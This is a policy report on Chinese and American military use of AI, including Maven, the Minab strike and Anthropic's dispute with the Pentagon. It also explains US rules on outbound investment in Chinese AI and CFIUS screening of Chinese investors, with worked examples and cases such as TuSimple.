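Chinese defence experts doubt that the PLA can make good use of AI. CSET collected their complaints from 59 Chinese journal articles published from 2020 to 2022. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of the articles, and engineers or researchers in the arms industry wrote 16. Many of the experts thought China was still behind the United States.

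The experts were particularly worried about data. They thought that the PLA was poor at collecting, managing and analysing military data, and that it needed better sensors. They also criticised its technical standards and testing methods. Many did not trust AI enough to use it in combat, where they feared it might kill civilians, fire on friendly troops, or start or escalate a war. The US military appears to have some of the same problems with network security, battlefield communications and the trustworthiness of its systems.

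The articles all predate the models the PLA is now requesting. Authors may have held back criticism for fear of censorship, or lacked access to secret programmes. Experts who want bigger research budgets also have a reason to stress weaknesses. But better commercial models would not by themselves fix bad sensor data or poor testing, so the complaints are probably still partly valid.

The PLA also faces obstacles in personnel and procurement. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick questions whether it has enough technically skilled staff, and whether an organisation that makes decisions at the top can benefit from software meant to help commanders decide. The PLA wants such software partly because it considers its officers weak, as Probasco and colleagues note, but officers who lack judgement may also be the least able to tell when its advice is wrong.

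New vendors still face high barriers to military procurement, and state companies remain sheltered from competition for major weapons. McFaul and colleagues found that all three types of supplier won about 61% to 63% of their recorded bids. These similar rates don't establish that suppliers compete on equal terms, because the notices list only the best three bids on each contract and so omit many losing bids. Small suppliers also bring problems. One private company that had won some of the PLA's largest contracts for installing DeepSeek later received a one-year ban from military procurement for falsifying bid documents.

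The claim that civilian AI becomes military AI is right in that the PLA can get China's best open models at little cost and is trying to use them. But it is not publicly known how much this has improved the PLA's ability to fight.

### How the Pentagon buys AI

The Pentagon also needs commercial companies, because they develop most of the technology with their own money. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms. They mostly saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contract rules, and they wanted quick awards and negotiable terms. Bowne recommended more use of "other transactions", which are agreements exempt from much of normal procurement law.

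In June 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, and in July it signed agreements with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, each also worth up to $200 million. The combined ceiling of $800 million is more than the total value of the PLA contracts with listed prices in CSET's two-year collection. This does not prove that the Pentagon spends more on AI, because it may spend less than the ceiling and the comparison leaves out the PLA's secret contracts. Unlike most of the deals in the Chinese notices, the Pentagon's agreements are openly acknowledged and made directly with the leading AI developers.

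Maven, the best-known result of such business, began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. Google worked on it but let its contract lapse after thousands of employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data-analysis company that has always sold to the military and intelligence agencies, became the main contractor. Its Maven Smart System now combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one screen, marks possible targets and helps staff match them with weapons.

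### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used Maven heavily in the war on Iran that it and Israel began on 28 February 2026. The system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or roughly one every minute and a half, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That rate would have strained any system of checking, but it alone does not prove that nobody looked carefully, because many people can check targets at the same time.

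One strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

The three explanations could all be true, but they place responsibility differently. If the intelligence was out of date, a human analyst using paper files could have chosen the same building. AI would still matter if it surfaced the old entry without flagging its age, or if it sped up targeting so much that people had too little time to notice the error. No published evidence establishes whether Maven proposed the school as a target, or what the people who approved the strike saw on their screens.

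Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Even a model's developer may not know what the military does with it once it runs inside a classified system.

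### Anthropic's refusal

By then Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon over the company's terms of use. It had supplied Claude for classified work but would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In its new AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon called for contracts to permit "any lawful use", and officials pressed Anthropic to drop both restrictions.

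The Pentagon said it had no plans to do either thing, and that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with the data on Americans that the government can legally buy.

Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. They also threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that can keep a supplier out of military work. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Within hours OpenAI reached an agreement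 with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits.

Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

Anthropic could refuse without having its technology seized, and its executives could criticise the government openly. But refusing put its government business at risk, and the designation threatened its dealings with other military contractors. Despite the refusal, Maven reportedly used Claude in the war, in strikes that began the day after Trump's order.

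### Compulsion, refusal and disclosure

Chinese law gives the state broader powers to compel companies than American law does. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to assist intelligence work, and the 2010 National Defence Mobilisation Law lets the authorities requisition civilian property and services once they have ordered a mobilisation. The US government can also compel companies under the Defense Production Act, even in peacetime, but an American company can challenge such an order in court, as it can a demand for data.

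Public records, though, show the PLA using incentives to attract suppliers. At least 3,789 organisations appeared as bidders in CSET's notices. A public contract can lead to invitation-only work with higher profits, and registered military suppliers can get subsidies. A company can presumably decline to bid, but whether it could refuse a specific request from the PLA is much less clear. No leading Chinese AI developer is known to have publicly refused one. Companies may be willing, they may object in private, or the PLA may rarely need to ask because it can use their models' weights for free.

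American companies have publicly refused military work, but not always permanently. Google left Project Maven in 2018 and pledged not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the pledge in February 2025. Competitors can also take the work, as Palantir and OpenAI did, so one firm's refusal affects which company supplies the military more than whether the military gets the technology.

Neither military is very open about how it uses AI. PLA notices sometimes reveal a surprising amount about what a unit wants, but China has no independent press or legislature to ask what became of it. In the United States, lawsuits, leaks and congressional questions have revealed far more, including much of what the public knows about Anthropic's contract, but not yet the Pentagon's findings on Minab.

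## What has American money done for Chinese AI, and what may it still do?

American investors backed many Chinese AI companies in the 2010s, when few laws limited such investment. The US government has restricted it since January 2025, and the Treasury Department now proposes to forbid most new American investment in Chinese AI developers that are not listed on a stock exchange.

### What an investor brings besides cash

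A venture fund that invests in a start-up usually gives it more than money. One of the fund's partners may join the board and advise the founders on hiring, pricing or when to expand. The fund can also introduce the company to customers and other investors, and help it recruit engineers. A well-known fund makes the company more credible to later investors and job applicants, who assume that the fund checked it carefully.

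American officials worry mainly about the managerial help and contacts that come with American investment, since China has plenty of cash of its own. In the 2010s, people who had already built several large technology companies were harder to find there than money. President Biden's executive order of August 2023 listed "managerial assistance" and "investment and talent networks" among these benefits.

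There is decent evidence that such help matters. Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend (2016), in *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, studied new airline routes that shortened the trip between American venture funds and companies they had already backed. Companies whose investors could visit more easily produced about 3% more patents and were slightly more likely to list on a stock exchange. The effect was small, and the companies were American, so the study doesn't show whether an American fund gives a Chinese company anything that a good Chinese fund would not.

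### How much Americans invested

The most widely cited count of American investments in Chinese AI companies comes from CSET's *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (Weinstein and Luong, 2023), which used Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-up funding. It found 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021, and 167 American investors took part in 401 of them, or about 17%.

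Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion, 37% of all the money Chinese AI companies raised in the period. This total includes money from non-American investors, because Crunchbase usually gives the size of a funding round and not what each investor paid. If an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, the whole $100 million counts. The American contribution must have been smaller than $40.2 billion, but the data do not show by how much.

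GGV Capital, a Californian venture firm, took part in 43 deals, more than any other American investor. The investment arms of the chipmakers Qualcomm and Intel took part in 13 and 11, respectively. About nine in ten of the American deals were at the venture stage, when a company is young and an investor's advice is likely to matter most.

The database misses undisclosed deals, and it's not always clear which investors are American. GGV, for example, had offices in both California and Shanghai, so some of the advice counted as American may have come from Chinese partners who already lived in China. The count also ends in 2021, and venture investment in China by US-based investors then fell from $32.9 billion that year to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook figures that Reuters reported in August 2023. American restrictions on such investment were not yet in force, so they cannot have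 caused the drop directly, though some investors may have anticipated them.

### The House investigation of five venture firms

In February 2024 the House Select Committee on China published *The CCP's Investors*, an investigation of GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital China and Walden International. It found that the firms had put at least $1.9 billion into Chinese AI companies and more than $1 billion into chip companies. The committee alleged that this money had helped companies that support the PLA, state surveillance or the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

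The committee used "support" broadly, relying on evidence such as a company's presence on an American government list, sales to the PLA or the police, and partnerships with arms manufacturers. GGV had invested in Megvii, a facial recognition company that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, not over weapons. Sequoia's Chinese arm had backed 4Paradigm, which had a PLA contract. The $1.9 billion is what the firms invested in whole companies, most of whose business may have been civilian, so it does not measure how much American money paid for military work.

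Sequoia replied that it took national security seriously and had procedures for complying with American law. It had also separated from its Chinese arm, now called HongShan, at the end of 2023. GGV said it had always followed the law and was trying to sell some of the stakes the committee had criticised. Qualcomm said its investments made up less than 2% of the total in the report. The investments were generally legal when the firms made them, so the committee asked Congress for new restrictions.

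### The rules in force since January 2025

Biden's order told the Treasury to write regulations but did not itself stop any deals. The regulations, which lawyers call Part 850 after their place in the federal code, took effect on 2 January 2025. They apply to American citizens, residents and companies, and to foreign companies that Americans control. They cover chips, quantum computing and AI, and target only China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

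Part 850 forbids some investments and requires investors to report others to the Treasury within 30 days of completing them. The Treasury does not approve deals in advance, although lawyers call the system "reverse CFIUS". Investors must work out which category a deal falls into, and they can be liable for what they had reason to know as well as what they knew. The restrictions cover buying shares, making loans that can be converted into shares, forming joint ventures, and building new operations in China. They also cover some stakes in foreign funds that are likely to invest there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*.

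The rules on American investment in Chinese AI depend on what a system is for and how much computation went into training it. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops AI exclusively for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that intends its AI for such use. They also may not invest in one that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion), or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. They must report an investment if the company has trained a model with more than 10^23 operations, or if it intends its AI for controlling robots or for certain cybersecurity work.

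The threshold for the ban soon looked too high. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words), using 37 billion of the model's weights for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so V3 needed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the limit. Unless DeepSeek intended V3 for a forbidden use, the model alone would not have barred an American from investing in the company, though the investment would have had to be reported.

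### What the Treasury proposes

Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, so a later president cannot end it just by revoking Biden's order. The Act extended the programme to supercomputing and hypersonic systems, and to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. In January, Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) predicted no major effect on American investment flows. But the Act let the Treasury decide which technologies to forbid, and on 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed much stricter regulations, known as Part 851.

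The proposal would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any "super intelligence system" (SI system), a term for AI systems in general. Stan (2026), in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*, traces the wording to an executive order of 29 September in which President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence". In *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), Rhodium Group interprets the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including software agents, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones.

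| What the Chinese company develops | Part 850 (in force) | Part 851 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| AI intended for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Banned | Banned |
| A model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Banned | Banned |
| A model trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 operations | Report | Banned |
| AI intended to control robots | Report | Banned |
| Most other AI systems | No restriction | Banned |

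Rhodium Group says the Treasury dropped the compute thresholds because AI is changing too fast for a single number to pick out the advanced models. V3 supports that argument. A flat ban is also easier to apply, since an investor no longer has to find out how a start-up trained its model, but it treats a company making homework software the same as one building a targeting system.

The proposal would also count more companies as Chinese. Under Part 850, this depends mainly on where a company is incorporated or has its headquarters, and whether Chinese owners hold at least half of it. The proposal adds companies whose management a Chinese person or body can direct, by contract or any other means, and companies that do most of their business in China. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury wants to avoid repeating its difficulty with Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and took money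 from the American fund Benchmark. Under the proposed wording, a company in Singapore or London might count as Chinese simply because a Chinese citizen runs it.

The proposal would forbid deals that normally only need reporting if the Chinese company or one of its affiliates is on the 1260H list. This would make little difference to investment in AI developers, which the flat ban covers anyway, but it would affect investment in chip companies. For example, an American could normally invest in a Chinese company that tests ordinary chips and report the deal, but not if the company were an affiliate of Alibaba.

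American executives at foreign companies must already stay out of decisions to make investments that would be illegal for an American. The proposal would also require them to notify the Treasury themselves of any reportable deal they knowingly direct.

None of this is law yet. The proposal, the US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), is open for public comment until 7 December 2026. According to Wiley Rein's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), Congress requires a final version by 13 March 2027, the changes would not be retroactive, and the current Part 850 rules apply in the meantime.

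### What would stay legal

Americans could still buy shares in Chinese AI companies on a stock exchange. Zhipu, for example, is listed in Hong Kong. Part 850 exempts these purchases unless the investor also gets special rights, such as a board seat. This distinction fits the official concern about advice and contacts, because someone who buys shares through a broker provides neither. But it also leaves a large source of capital open. Although money paid for existing shares goes to the seller and not the company, early investors are more willing to back a start-up if they expect to be able to sell their shares later.

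Under Part 850, an American may also be a limited partner in a foreign fund that backs Chinese AI if the commitment is no more than $2 million, or if the fund promises by contract not to use the money for forbidden deals. A university endowment can invest a large sum in a Chinese fund that makes this promise, although its money may free other partners' money for AI.

Press reports differ on whether a proposed exemption for small deals would cover the investment ban or only the reporting requirement. Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, reported for the Associated Press that the regulations would apply only to investments above $50,000, which would exempt smaller ones from both. Other accounts describe $50,000 as a threshold for reporting alone. The COINS Act supports the first reading. According to Reed Smith's *Outbound investment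 rules expanded*, the Act includes small deals among its "excepted transactions", which would normally be exempt from both the ban and reporting, and lets the Treasury set the amount. However, the Treasury could apply the exemption more narrowly, so the Act alone does not settle whether an American could invest $40,000 in a Chinese AI developer.

### One deal under both versions

Suppose an American venture fund wants to pay $10 million for 8% of a private company in Shenzhen that makes warehouse robots. The company uses fewer than 10^23 operations to train its own model for steering them, and it sells only to civilian customers.

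Part 850 allows the fund to invest, but because the company is Chinese and develops AI to control robots, the fund must report the deal to the Treasury within 30 days of closing. This applies to a stake of any size, since the rules set no minimum percentage for shares in a private company. If the company intended the model for PLA vehicles, or were on the Entity List, the fund could not invest.

Under the proposed Part 851, the fund could not buy the stake. The company's robots run on a model, so it counts as developing an SI system, and neither its civilian customers nor the small amount of training would exempt the deal. Moving the headquarters to Singapore would probably not exempt it either if the company still did most of its work in Shenzhen.

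If the fund closed the deal before the new regulations took effect, it could presumably keep its 8%, since the regulations would not be retroactive. But any further purchase would be a new transaction, subject to them. Start-ups usually raise money several times, so the fund's share might shrink as the company issued new stock to others. Once the company listed, however, the fund could buy more shares on the exchange.

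### Enforcement so far

In the programme's first 21 months, the US Treasury Department received about 100 reports of investments in chips and AI. The number is small, perhaps because few Americans were still making such investments or because some did not report them. The Treasury says it has watched the market for deals that investors failed to report or should not have made.

The US Treasury issued its first penalty under the Outbound Investment Security Program in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026). Amidi, the American parent company of Plug and Play Tech Center, which introduces start-ups to large companies and investors, had to pay $200,000. *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) explains that in April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled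 by Amidi invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots.

The Treasury penalised Amidi for failing to report the investment. It did not accuse Amidi of making a forbidden investment, and had not yet penalised anyone for doing so. The penalty was more than twice the investment, but it could have been higher. The usual maximum is twice the value of the deal or a fixed sum (about $378,000 in 2025), whichever is larger. A large fund could therefore face a penalty of hundreds of millions of dollars, and Stan reports that under the proposal the Treasury could also force investors to sell their stakes.

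The sums involved can also be small. A robotics company could easily have found $92,478 elsewhere, so any real advantage Noematrix gained from the investment probably came through Plug and Play's contacts, though there is no public evidence that it gained one. Under Part 851, Amidi could not have made the same investment even if it had reported it.

### Would a ban make much difference?

Critics say that China can replace American money, and the evidence largely supports them. State money already dominates Chinese private equity, and DeepSeek became prominent without outside investors. The value of American investors' advice and contacts is harder to assess, but China may no longer need those either. The people who ran Sequoia's Chinese business still run it as HongShan, with the experience they gained before the split. A ban on American investment might have slowed the growth of China's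 venture industry in 2015, but by 2027 Chinese investors will already know how to run that industry themselves.

Supporters answer that American investment still speeds up Chinese AI. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can advance military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". This is plausible for a young company that the state has not noticed, but neither CSET nor the House committee measured what Chinese companies would have lost without their American backers. The moral argument for a ban is that Americans should not profit from companies that arm a rival or help it watch its citizens, and it holds even if China can replace every dollar. It is a better argument for banning investment in PLA suppliers than in all Chinese AI.

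Another objection is that investors from other countries will take the Americans' place, as some already have. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that Prosperity7, a fund belonging to the Saudi oil company Aramco, had joined a funding round for Zhipu. In January 2025 the European Commission asked EU governments to review their companies' investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum computing, but did not ask them to stop any. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar restrictions. Until they do, a US ban leaves Chinese companies free to raise money from other countries, though a Saudi fund may not have the Silicon Valley contacts that American officials worry about.

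Investors also learn about China from the companies they back. A fund with a seat on a Chinese start-up's board sees the company's costs, its engineers' progress and its trouble getting chips, much of which never becomes public. It's unclear how much of this reaches the American government, and a fund that hopes to make money in China has reasons to keep quiet. But Part 850 gives the Treasury some information, because investors have to describe the deals they report. If the Treasury bans investment in all AI developers, most of those reports will stop, and it will know less about which Chinese start-ups are attracting money and from whom.

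## What can a Chinese investor learn from an American AI company?

Chinese investors can learn about the American companies they back in much the same way that American funds learn about Chinese ones. What they learn depends more on their rights as investors than on how much they invested. Even an investor with a board seat would not normally receive a model's weights, so investors are more likely to gain know-how than a working copy of the technology.

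### How a stake gives access

Investors can learn about a company's technology before they invest. Due diligence lets them check its finances, contracts and technology while they decide. An AI start-up trying to impress them may explain how it prepares its training data or which methods it tried and dropped, and a competitor who knows which experiments failed can avoid repeating them.

A director appointed by the investor reads the board papers and votes on budgets, senior hires and major deals. A board observer usually gets the same papers but has no vote. Smaller investors often negotiate information rights, which normally cover financial reports but can extend to technical ones. A joint project may reveal more than any of these because engineers from both companies work on the same problem. A large shareholder can also press the company to hire a particular person, open an office in China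 or sell to a favoured customer. Most investors do these things for commercial reasons.

ODNI's *Protecting U.S. Emerging Technology Companies from Investment by Foreign Threat Actors*, a bulletin from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, describes how a hostile investor might exploit such companies. The investor may ask for sensitive data during due diligence, look for companies short of cash, or hide the source of its money by routing it through intermediaries in the United States or a third country. It may also become a limited partner in an American fund. The bulletin notes that some limited partners are passive, while others gain influence or see confidential data.

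In one of the bulletin's examples, a British company agreed to a takeover by a Chinese investor and began handing over technology in return for part of the price. The investor then abandoned the purchase, leaving the company facing bankruptcy. Other American and European companies have alleged that Chinese investors made offers, obtained their data and withdrew. The bulletin names none of these companies, so outsiders cannot check what happened or hear the investors' side. It also says that some of the warning signs it lists are routine legal tactics.

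### How much Chinese money is involved

Concern about these investments grew after Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh studied them for the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office. They circulated a draft in 2017 and published the study in January 2018. They found that Chinese investors had taken part in 10% to 16% of American venture deals from 2015 to 2017. They argued that no part of the US government had a full picture of the technology leaving through such deals, and that CFIUS could not review many of them.

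CSET later examined thousands of American start-ups and their investors. It found that 20% of the top AI start-ups had at least one Chinese investor, although only 5% of their investors were Chinese. Funding rounds with at least one Chinese investor raised about $3 billion of the $21 billion these start-ups had collected. Like CSET's count of American money in China, the $3 billion includes what the other investors in those rounds paid. Neither study measured how much technology the investors obtained.

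Chinese direct investment in the United States, which covers buying companies and building factories, has since collapsed. It was $46 billion in 2016 and $29 billion in 2017, then fell by 84% in 2018, according to Fortune's *Chinese Direct Investment in the U.S. Is Plummeting* (2019). Chinese venture investment still reached a record $3.1 billion in 2018. *Why Chinese FDI in the US Won't Rebound* (Meyer, Hanemann and colleagues, 2026) puts newly announced direct investment in 2025 at less than $3 billion. New direct investment from all countries came to $232.2 billion that year, according to ITIF's *After Three Years of Decline, US FDI Rebounded in 2025* (2026), although that figure counts spending rather than announcements.

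Private equity and venture deals have also declined. S&P Global (2026) counted $5.96 billion of American deals with backers from mainland China or Hong Kong in 2025, down from $26.11 billion in 2021, and the number of deals fell from 438 to 164. These totals probably overstate the Chinese contribution, because S&P Global's largest such deal in the US and Europe was a $6.1 billion offer in which a Hong Kong company was one of four bidders. None of these recent figures is specific to AI.

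American screening explains only part of the fall in Chinese investment. Meyer and colleagues point out that China tightened its own controls on money leaving the country in 2017, a year before Congress strengthened CFIUS. But investment fell more steeply in the United States. Tian reported in the South China Morning Post that it had dropped 90% there from its 2014–2017 peak, compared with 57% worldwide.

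### How CFIUS reviews a deal

CFIUS first checks whether it has authority over a deal. It can review any transaction that could give a foreign person control of an American business in any industry. Before 2018 it could do little about smaller stakes. That year, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act let it review minority investments in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, which lawyers call TID businesses.

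A minority stake in a TID business becomes a "covered investment" if it brings any of three things. The regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Covered investment*, lists them as:

- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, an observer's place, or the right to nominate someone;
- a part in major decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting shares.

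The rule sets no minimum stake. A 1% stake with a board observer seat is a covered investment, but a 9% stake with none of these rights is not.

An AI start-up isn't automatically a TID business. "Critical technology" mostly means weapons technology and items that need an export licence, and much commercial AI software is neither. A company can also qualify because of the data it holds, such as health or location records on more than a million people.

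Most filings are voluntary, but two kinds of deal require one at least 30 days before closing. eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, from the official online edition of federal regulations, requires a filing for certain investments in companies whose critical technology would need an export licence to reach the investor. The second kind, defined in eCFR's *Substantial interest*, is a deal in which an investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in a TID business and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the investor. If the investor is a fund with a general partner, only the state's share of the general partner counts towards the 49%. A Chinese province could therefore supply most of a fund's money without triggering this second requirement.

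The parties to a deal can file a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days, and CFIUS can add an investigation of up to 45 more. If CFIUS finds a risk, it can negotiate or impose conditions, such as keeping the investor away from certain technology, requiring an approved security officer or separating computer networks. If conditions would not be enough, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it or order the buyer to sell. Many buyers withdraw before that point. Once CFIUS clears a deal, it normally can't review it again unless the parties misled the committee or broke their agreement.

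CFIUS's annual report for 2025 lists 33 notices from Chinese investors, more than from any other country. Many must have been repeat filings, because Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most distinct transactions. Chinese investors made only eight filings for critical technology companies, compared with 20 by Japanese investors. CFIUS also looks for unreported deals. In 2025, it identified thousands of possible cases, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine.

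### What changed in 2025

In its *America First Investment Policy*, a presidential memorandum of February 2025, the White House promised to use CFIUS to keep investors with Chinese ties out of American technology and other strategic sectors. Investors from allied countries would face fewer restrictions the more they distanced themselves from China. The White House also promised to stop using open-ended security agreements for investors from "foreign adversary" countries. That could leave CFIUS with a simpler choice between approving a Chinese deal and blocking it.

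In the same memorandum, the administration welcomes passive investment "from all foreign persons", including Chinese ones. It defines passive investment as a non-controlling stake with no governance rights, no influence over management and no access to private technical information. This keeps the 2018 reform's basic distinction between passive and other investment.

It also calls for Congress to extend CFIUS's power over "greenfield" investments, in which a foreign owner sets up a new American company instead of buying one. A Chinese owner who starts a company in California to sell servers currently needs no CFIUS review in most cases. The memorandum could not change that law by itself. *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, concludes that the policy has not yet meaningfully changed how the committee works. CFIUS imposed conditions in 25 cases in 2025, the same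 number as in 2024.

The Treasury is developing a fast track for allied investors called the Known Investor Program. Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) explains that the criteria proposed in February 2026 depend on an investor's record with CFIUS and its ties to adversary countries, with no fixed list of eligible nationalities. Applicants would also have to give details of their limited partners, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Better, Faster and Stronger* (2026).

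### A province invests through an American fund

Suppose a Californian venture fund buys 10% of an American start-up that makes AI software for guiding drones and has a contract with the US Air Force. The fund takes a board seat. A company owned by a Chinese province is one of the fund's limited partners and supplied 10% of its money, so the province's indirect economic interest in the start-up is about 1%. Americans own and run the general partner, which makes all the fund's decisions. Exporting the software to China would require a licence, which makes the start-up a TID business.

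CFIUS would probably have no power to review this investment. The fund is American, so its board seat does not give CFIUS jurisdiction, and the Chinese limited partner has none of the rights that would make its indirect stake a covered investment. eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds* reaches the same conclusion in an almost identical example. A few changes to the facts would alter the result.

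| Fact | Could CFIUS review it? |
|---|---|
| The limited partner receives only the fund's accounts and valuations | No |
| It sits on an advisory committee that has no power over investments and sees no technical secrets | No |
| It doubles its share of the fund to 20% but gains no new rights | Not for that reason alone |
| The fund passes it the start-up's unpublished designs | Yes |
| It may nominate an observer to the start-up's board | Yes |
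| It can dismiss the general partner on its own | Yes, probably, because the fund itself may count as foreign |

If the fund shared the designs, the limited partner would probably have to file. In an example in the regulations, a foreign limited partner with access to technical information must file even when the fund itself is exempt.

Ordinary privileges written into a fund's documents can turn a passive investor into an active one. Buchalter's *Borderline* (2026) warns that the right to invest alongside the fund, a committee seat or detailed reports may accidentally create a covered transaction. CFIUS may also consider whether several foreign limited partners are acting together, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Is Your U.S.-Sponsored Private Equity Fund a Foreign Person for CFIUS Purposes* (2021).

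The Air Force contract does not by itself bring the deal before CFIUS. If the start-up sold the Air Force ordinary scheduling software that needed no licence and held no sensitive data, it might not be a TID business. The limited partner could then see technical plans without making a covered investment. But the Pentagon has its own checks. A contractor that handles classified information must disclose foreign ownership, and agencies must vet small companies that seek certain federal research awards. The start-up could lose government work over an investment that CFIUS had no power to review.

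The fund might avoid one of the proposed bars to the fast track. According to PolicyRisk, the Treasury's criteria would exclude an investor if an adversary government held more than 10% of it, and the province holds exactly 10% of the fund. The fund is American, so it wouldn't need the fast track for this deal, but the example shows that a small difference in ownership can determine whether an investor is excluded.

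### TuSimple's security agreement

TuSimple, which developed AI for driving trucks, is one of the few publicly documented cases involving an American AI business. It operated in San Diego and China. One of its major shareholders was Sun Dream, an affiliate of the Chinese social media company Sina, according to Pandaily's *Autonomous Driving Startup TuSimple Agrees to U.S. Regulations*. CFIUS was concerned about the shareholder and the Chinese operations.

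In February 2022 TuSimple signed a security agreement. Bloomberg News reported that the company would withhold source code and algorithms from its Chinese division, appoint a security officer and set up a committee to report to CFIUS. Two directors with links to Sina agreed to leave the board.

About a week after signing the agreement, TuSimple began sending self-driving data to Foton, a Chinese truck manufacturer, according to correspondence obtained by the Wall Street Journal. *TuSimple sent sensitive self-driving data to China after US national security agreement*, a summary of the Journal's report, says the transfers continued until the company's deadline for complying, six months later. CFIUS investigated and found that the transfers had not technically violated the agreement, presumably because the deadline had not passed. The company paid $6 million over other matters, without admitting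 fault. Self Drive News' *TuSimple Reaches Agreement on CFIUS Investigation* describes these matters as temporary vacancies in security posts and questions about the transfer of some intellectual property.

Bloomberg Government's *Saga of Chinese Trucking Firm Exposes US National Security Gaps* (2025) adds that Sina chairman Charles Chao's company was backing a second self-driving truck venture, Hydron, by June 2022. An investor with stakes in two competitors has a conflict of interest, but this does not prove that Chao gave Hydron anything from TuSimple. In *Hawley Letter to AG Bondi on Export Violations* (2025), Senator Josh Hawley relied on press reports when he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether TuSimple had broken export controls.

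TuSimple itself made the documented transfers to a business partner, so removing the shareholder's directors could not have stopped them. A ban on sharing that took effect when the agreement was signed might have. The case is therefore better evidence of a badly timed agreement than of what shareholders can learn.

### Are hidden limited partners a serious gap?

American venture funds rarely publish the names of their limited partners, and a start-up they invest in may not know who those partners are. Swift and Soh (2026) argue in *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews* that hidden ownership is the main weakness in American screening. Anyone can set up a company in Delaware within minutes without disclosing its owners, and CFIUS cannot examine the more than two million companies formed in the United States each year.

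Their best example is Canyon Bridge, a Silicon Valley firm that offered $1.3 billion of Chinese state money for the American chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor in 2016. Canyon Bridge at first planned to avoid a CFIUS review but agreed to file after Lattice and its lawyers objected. President Trump blocked the deal in September 2017. The case is good evidence that the Chinese state has used an American firm as a front, but CFIUS reviewed the deal under powers it had before the 2018 reform.

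In another case, the Chinese group Fosun acquired Wright USA, an insurer of CIA and FBI staff, in 2015. CFIUS examined the deal only after Fosun had gained access to the insurer's records. Screening failed here, but the case was a takeover by a well-known company rather than an investment by a secret limited partner.

In June 2026 ProPublica published details from a private list of investors in funds run by Tomales Bay Capital, an American firm that bought SpaceX shares and sold interests in them. At least a dozen investors had addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia, and each had invested between $800,000 and $40 million from 2018 to 2021. One $15 million investment came from an entity belonging to David Su, whose Beijing venture firm had backed Chinese satellite companies. ProPublica had earlier reported testimony that SpaceX considered Chinese investors acceptable if they invested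 through offshore vehicles.

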